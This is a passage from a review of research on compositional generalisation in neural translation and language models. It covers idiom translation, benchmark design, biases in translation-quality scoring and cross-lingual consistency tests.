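To test whether this internal information affects the translation, the researchers removed some of it. They trained 50 simple classifiers in sequence to distinguish figurative idioms with non-literal translations from literal uses, deleting the information each classifier had relied on before training the next. They then reran the models on sentences whose idioms had received non-literal translations. On average, between 27% (for Swedish) and 40% (for Spanish) of an idiom's translations became literal. The Dutch translation of "we don't see eye to eye" changed from a correct phrase about not agreeing to *we zien geen oog tegen oog* ("we see no eye against eye"). The rest of the sentence usually changed little.

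The control experiment makes this result less impressive. When the researchers removed information about how common the idiom's words are, between 27% and 34% of the translations became literal. The two interventions had the same effect for German and Swedish and differed by two percentage points for Dutch. The largest gap was ten points, for Spanish. The experiment therefore does little to isolate a signal specific to idioms. It better supports another of the researchers' conclusions, that idiomatic translations are brittle and that the models fall back on literal ones when information is lost.

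They also inferred a causal link between attention and idiomatic translation, because the intervention made the attention weights more like those for literal phrases. But the intervention changed both the weights and the translations, so it cannot show that one caused the other.

Dankers, Lucas and Titov warned that training methods that encourage compositional translation might make models translate idioms less well, and recommended testing for this. The warning applies to later methods such as *Joint Dropout*.

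### Idioms in large language models

Large language models have improved idiom translation substantially, but studies of models from the past few years still find many literal translations. The only English-Dutch evidence here is one example from April 2025, when Dankers asked GPT-4o mini to translate a sentence in which "chickens came home to roost" and it produced *kippen kwamen thuis om te rusten* ("chickens came home to rest"). When Dankers asked about the translation, the model's reply identified the mistake, so it could evidently produce the idiom's meaning when asked, although it had not used that meaning in the translation.

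Studies of other languages give a better idea of how common such mistakes are. In *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation*, Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025) examined 900 translations by nine systems, using source text from news, Wikipedia, social media and other web pages. The best system, GPT-4, made errors in 28% of cases. The systems translated some idioms literally and left out part or all of others. In *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a study of idioms and proverbs, human judges accepted 65% of GPT-4.1's Persian equivalents for English expressions and 60% of Claude 3.7's. Both models often translated too literally.

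R'baiti et al. (2026), in *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija*, checked 100 English translations by GPT-4.1 of figurative expressions in Moroccan Arabic. They applied the label "literal translation" 43 times, far more often than any other error label. All these models are now old, so current models can probably do better than these figures suggest.

A model may handle idioms better if it reasons before it answers. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *G-IdiomAlign*, gave models an idiom and asked them to pick its equivalent in another language from four options. One wrong option was a word-for-word translation, one shared a word with that translation, and one fitted the context but had the opposite meaning. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose correctly 54% of the time when it answered directly and 63% when it reasoned first. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 65%. A bias towards literal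 translations was one of the main causes of error across the models.

A perfect score may not have been attainable, however. Ye and colleagues had language models check samples of the reference pairs, excluding Chinese-English, and the models rated about 69% as fully equivalent and 92% as at least partly equivalent.

Strong models can also make the opposite mistake and give an idiomatic meaning to a literal phrase. In *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026) collected idioms in 18 languages and had native speakers write sentences that used them figuratively or, where possible, literally. GPT-5 also drafted short dialogues, which the native speakers revised. Models had to choose the phrase's meaning from four options, which always included the figurative and the literal meaning.

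| Correct answers in Chinese, Japanese and Russian | Figurative uses | Literal uses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 40% |
| Mixtral 8×7B, an older open model | 79% | 67% |

GPT-5.2 identified the figurative meanings about as well without any context (98%), so it could have answered the figurative questions from memory. It needed the context to recognize literal uses, and it usually got those wrong. The wording of the question may have contributed, since "What does the phrase mean?" sounds like a request for a dictionary definition. A model translating the whole sentence isn't asked that question and may do better. A test of idioms still needs literal uses, because on the figurative examples alone, the two strongest models would appear to have almost no problem in these languages.

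The methods for scoring translations are also biased towards literal ones. In *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation*, Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026) tested programs that rate translations without comparing them to a human reference. They wrote or collected 163 English sentences with idioms and gave each a literal and an idiomatic translation in one of nine languages. The idiomatic French version of "when pigs fly", for example, is *quand les poules auront des dents* ("when hens have teeth"). They also joined the sentences into longer passages.

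Most of the 11 specialised scorers and ten language models that they tested preferred the literal versions in at least some languages. The 2022 version of COMETKiwi, a widely used scorer, preferred them in all nine. Only two versions of the specialised scorer MetricX-24 and the language model Gemma-4-31B consistently preferred the idiomatic versions. With reasoning switched on, Gemma's average score for the literal versions was between 28% and 49% of its average for the idiomatic ones. Larger models generally did better, but the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 still preferred literal translations in most of the languages. Marmonier and colleagues suggest that its training included too little non-English text. Developers also use such scores to choose between candidate translations, so a scorer with this bias would lead them to pick the literal one.

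## Should compositionality be tested on natural data?

Dankers and colleagues conclude by calling for benchmarks built on real data, since even a perfect score on SCAN doesn't show whether a network would use context when a sentence requires it. They also prefer translation to semantic parsing, a common alternative in which a network turns sentences into logical formulas or database queries. Experts design those formulas, while translations are ordinary sentences with the irregularities of natural language.

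### Two difficulties with translation

A translation is an imperfect stand-in for a sentence's meaning, because the same sentence has many correct translations. Dankers and colleagues give the example of a network that changes *atleet* ("athlete") to *sporter* ("sportsman") because of a distant, unrelated word. This behaviour is non-local, but they leave open whether it is a problem. Neither word is a mistake, though someone who needs predictable output will want the wording to stay the same.

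It is also hard to say when a model should work locally and when it should use the context. Dankers and colleagues want local processing to be the default. That is fairly easy to apply to template sentences, where the experimenters know the first half has no bearing on the second. For sentences from real text, somebody would have to judge case by case which context matters. The consistency score falls for useful and useless changes alike, so the researchers had to sort a sample of them by hand.

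### Do artificial tests mislead?

The paper cannot answer this directly, because all its networks learned from natural text and only the test sentences varied. The networks looked more local on synthetic sentences than on natural ones. Their translations were more consistent, though sentence length explains much of that difference, and they translated idioms literally more often. Averaged over the 20 idioms, the full models' highest rate of literal translation was 0.79 on synthetic sentences and 0.68 on natural ones. For "follow suit" the rates were 1.00 and 0.65. A researcher who tested only synthetic sentences would have overestimated how locally these networks work.

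But the test sentences did not have to be fully natural to avoid this mistake, at least in tests of consistency. When the first of two joined sentences changed, the full models' scores on semi-natural data were within 0.04 of their scores on natural data. Dankers and colleagues conclude that the extra control did not distort the results much.

Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) later made a more direct comparison in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, examining whether different compositionality benchmarks rank models in the same order. They used six kinds of model, including simple recurrent networks and two Transformers already trained on large amounts of text, T5 and BART. Two of their four datasets were artificial: SCAN, and COGS, which pairs template-like English sentences with logical formulas. The other two, GeoQuery and Spider, pair questions written by people with database queries.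 They used several ways of dividing each dataset into training and test examples, such as saving the longest examples for the test, which gave 18 tests in all.

For every two tests, Sun and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. Six models make 15 pairs. If two tests put C of those pairs in the same order and D in the opposite order, with no ties, then

τ = (C − D) / 15.

Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The average was 0.22, or roughly nine pairs in the same order and six in the opposite order. Only 10 of the 153 combinations of tests reached 0.7. Part of the disagreement is noise, since repeating the same test with models trained from different random starting points produced rankings with an average agreement of only 0.76.

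| Tests compared | Average τ |
|---|---|
| Both on human-written data | 0.54 |
| Both on artificial data | 0.22 |
| One of each | 0.19 |

These figures support the claim that success on an artificial test poorly predicts success on human-written data. The evidence that human-written tests agree better with each other is weaker. GeoQuery and Spider both involve database queries and were split by the same researchers, while SCAN and COGS have little in common apart from being artificial. Eight of the ten artificial tests came from SCAN, and some of them barely distinguish between models. On the test with the withheld command "jump", T5 scored 95% and the other five models scored at most 0.4%, so the order of those five is close to arbitrary. But Sun and colleagues found no general link between the difficulty of two tests and their agreement, so such cases probably don't explain the whole result.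 None of the four datasets involves translation.

Using the same definition of compositionality did little to make tests agree. Agreement was 0.32 between tests that divided different datasets in the same way, slightly lower than the 0.38 between tests that divided the same dataset in different ways. When the longest examples in all four datasets were reserved for the test, the average agreement was only 0.16.

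### The case for artificial data

Artificial data lets experimenters control what a model has already been trained on. Sun and colleagues showed how much this matters by replacing some words in COGS with invented ones that could not have appeared in the pretraining data of T5 and BART.

| Correct answers on new combinations in COGS | Original words | Invented words |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 83% | 50% |
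| BART | 79% | 45% |
| Transformer trained only on COGS | 56% | 58% |

T5 and BART seemed much better at generalising than the Transformer trained from scratch when tested with the original words, but they did worse than the Transformer with invented words. They had learned to use the invented words, since they still got nearly all of the ordinary test sentences right. They probably did better with the original words because their earlier training had included those words in the kinds of combination that COGS withholds. A similar check would be hard to run on a network trained on 69 million natural sentence pairs.

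Experimenters can also vary one property of an artificial language at a time. Valvoda, Saphra and colleagues generated datasets with finite-state transducers, simple machines that read symbols one by one and write output as they move between states. Networks learned the resulting languages either completely or not at all. The training data's coverage of each possible move mattered most, with a rough threshold of 400 examples per move.

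In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) studied tasks built from shared components and found that more data and larger networks were enough to produce compositional generalisation. Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes also saw consistency scores rise with more data, but the rise could reflect better generalisation, fewer errors of other kinds, or both. These explanations are easier to tell apart when each input has one right answer and the experimenter knows which combinations are new.

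In 2025, Dankers listed several limits of the translation study. Some of the test sentences were synthetic, the study covered only one language pair and one network architecture, and nothing enforced a gap between the training and test data. The last is the most serious for a study of generalisation, because when a phrase keeps its translation, the network may have built the translation from the phrase's parts or memorised it.

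### Two later translation benchmarks

Later researchers took opposite approaches to restoring the gap in translation. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2023), in *On Using Distribution-Based Compositionality Assessment to Evaluate Compositional Generalisation in Machine Translation*, kept real text and selected which sentences to use for training. They analysed English sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament into words and grammatical combinations of words, such as "vigilance" with the possessive "our" in "our vigilance is not partisan". A program then divided the sentences between training and testing so that the words were about equally common in both but the combinations differed.

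To measure the difference between the two sets, they used

D = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α),

where pₖ and qₖ are the shares of item k in the training and test data. D is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the sets have no items in common. For single words they set α to 0.5. For combinations they set it to 0.1, so that what counts is mainly whether a combination occurs in training at all, and not how often.

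They trained Transformers to translate from English into German, French, Greek and Finnish. The combinations in the training and test data were very similar in one setup and as different as possible in the other. Translation quality, measured by overlap with a human translation, was 4% to 8% lower when the combinations were different. For German, the score fell from 54.2 to 50.1.

This method keeps the variety of natural language, but it does not solve the problem of multiple correct translations. A lower overlap score may mean that the network combined words wrongly, or only that it produced another good wording. The program also left out combinations involving the 200 most common words or very rare words, so the test sentences still contain many familiar combinations. Moisio and colleagues ruled out sentence length as an explanation for the drop, but acknowledge that they have not conclusively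 shown that the benchmark measures compositional generalisation.

Kumon, Matsuoka and Yanaka (2024), in *Evaluating Structural Generalization in Neural Machine Translation*, removed the variation instead. They generated English sentences from a grammar and translated them into Japanese with hand-written rules that allow only one correct translation. Japanese word order is fairly flexible, but only the basic order counts as correct. An ambiguous sentence such as "The man noticed the girl in the house" always gets the same reading.

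Kumon and colleagues trained models on data that contained certain structures only in certain positions. For example, adjectives and relative clauses might be attached to objects in the training data but to subjects in the test. A Transformer trained from scratch translated 99% of ordinary test sentences exactly right, but only 49% of those with new combinations and 1% of those with relative clauses attached to subjects. Llama 2, a 2023 language model that they trained further on the task, got 99% of the ordinary sentences and 81% of the new combinations exactly right. They caution that Llama 2's original training data may have included the supposedly new structures.

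They also tested whether the sentences need to be natural. Their grammar produced many implausible sentences, so they had replaced nouns that did not suit the verbs. Without these replacements, Llama 2's score on new combinations fell only from 80.6% to 79.1%. Contrary to Dankers and colleagues, they concluded that synthetic data are good enough for evaluating compositional generalisation.

The experiment is too narrow for that conclusion. It compares two sets of artificial sentences, one somewhat more plausible than the other. In one case, the program changed "The teacher ate the bed that the teacher told to me" by replacing "bed" with "apple", and the new sentence is still unnatural. Dankers and colleagues' main reasons for using real language were that it contains idioms and requires choosing between readings, and neither set tests these. The result does suggest that implausible sentences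 are not a serious flaw in a test of grammatical structure.

### When nobody controls the training data

Both benchmarks depend on knowing what a network was trained on. In a workshop talk in 2026, Hupkes argued that traditional compositionality tests are nearly impossible to run on large language models, because researchers cannot control the training data and so cannot be sure that a combination is new to the model.

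Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, propose a method based on generating rules, which needs no division into training and test data. They tried it on a task of turning strings into grids and found various shortcomings in advanced models. The method avoids the problem of unknown training data, but the task is again artificial.

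Hupkes's alternative is to check whether a model gives the same answers in different languages. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, tried this with a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. They asked a question in English, had the model translate it into German, Italian, Dutch or Swedish, and then asked the translated question. They did the same with English paraphrases written by the model. Since the model wrote the new version, it should treat the two versions as equivalent.

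In an example from Ohmer and colleagues, the correct answer is Rabat, but the model answers "Marrakesh" in English and "Marrakesch" in German. They consider this consistent error stronger evidence of a shared understanding than two correct answers, because a model could have learned the correct answer separately in each language but is less likely to have learned the same mistake twice.

GPT-3.5 was often inconsistent:

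| Task | Same answer to both versions |
|---|---|
| Decide whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another | 51–83% |
| Decide whether two sentences have the same meaning | 68–82% |
| Choose the more plausible of two alternatives | over 84% |

Random variation explains only part of this. When the researchers asked for Olympic downhill medallists twice, the answers matched 89% of the time if the wording was identical and 62% if the second question was a paraphrase. Poor translations do not seem to be the main cause either, since using only the best ones changed the scores by less than three percentage points.

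Misunderstood instructions were a larger factor in some tasks. In the first row's task, translating only the instructions into German reduced consistency to 58%, while translating only the sentences left it at 89%. Much of the inconsistency in that task therefore came from misunderstanding the instructions rather than the sentences.

*MultiLoKo*, a benchmark that Hupkes and Nikolay Bogoychev introduced in 2025, has 500 questions on locally relevant subjects for each of 31 languages. None of the 11 models they tested did well, and performance depended substantially on the question's language.

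Comparing short answers across languages largely avoids the problem that a sentence has many correct translations, and it extends the synonym test from single words to whole questions. Cross-lingual consistency is useful to measure, but it can't replace a test of compositionality because it doesn't test how a model combines the meanings of parts. A model could fail because it learned a fact in only one language, or pass because it had memorised the answer in both.

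### Should models follow rules?

Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, suggest that a language model's failure to follow strict rules may be "a feature rather than a bug", because people don't follow such rules either. Lake and Baroni introduced SCAN by observing that anyone who learns a new verb "dax" immediately understands "dax twice". But "think twice" means to hesitate, and "twice" in "work twice as hard" does not count repetitions. Similarly, COGS requires a model that has learned "Jane gave the cake to John" to generalise to "Jane gave John the cake", although the same change of word order produces "Explain him the problem", which English speakers find odd.

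Weissweiler and colleagues hold that speakers learn a vast network of constructions, which are patterns that carry meaning and have slots for other words. Because of the pattern "*time period* ago", for example, people understand the stops in "three rest stops ago" as a measure of time. Some constructions are almost as general as rules, so the theory also covers regular cases. Weissweiler and colleagues want researchers to study how models learn and extend these patterns, including how the patterns depend on context and frequency.

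They agree with Dankers and colleagues that arithmetic is a poor model for language, but they go further by rejecting local processing as the default, which Dankers and colleagues want to keep. Some of the translation results favour keeping it. For example, a network that turns "poets" into "pots" after an unrelated edit is not showing humanlike sensitivity to context. The argument about constructions is a better defence of idiomatic translations and harmless rewording than of mistakes like this one.

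Najoung Kim of Boston University, a co-creator of COGS, defends testing for compositionality but does not require systems to follow rules all the time. In the talk *What does it take to convince ourselves that a system is exhibiting compositionality?* (2025), Kim argues that a test is meaningful only if the researcher first specifies what the parts are, what they mean and which operations combine them. Otherwise, any Transformer passes trivially, because its output is always a function of its input and how its layers combine it.

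According to Kim, an AI system needs to be able to process language compositionally, but it need not do so every time. People store common phrases such as "I don't know" whole, and a model can do the same if the stored response is good. Compositional processing becomes important when the model has no suitable stored response.

If a model fails on a new example, it did not use the proposed method for that example. Success is weaker evidence, because the model may have reached the answer in another way. Kim therefore also tests the rival explanations. With Hayley Ross and Kathryn Davidson, Kim studied phrases such as "fake crowd". A fake crowd of paid actors is still a crowd, while one of dummies probably isn't. Sufficiently powerful language models gave similar answers to people, even for adjective-noun pairs that never occurred in a large collection of web text. The researchers then built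 a program that judged new pairs by analogy with known ones, and it explained only 12% of the variation in a model's answers. Kim infers that analogy is not the core mechanism, though a better analogical program might explain more. Kim also concedes that the result does not prove that the models compose meanings.

By this standard, the idiom experiments give some evidence in the translation networks' favour. The networks translated "out of the blue" word for word when it appeared among random words, so they could translate the phrase literally even though they had memorised its idiomatic translation. The consistency tests are harder to interpret this way, because a changed translation shows that a network did not process that sentence strictly locally, but not that it was unable to.
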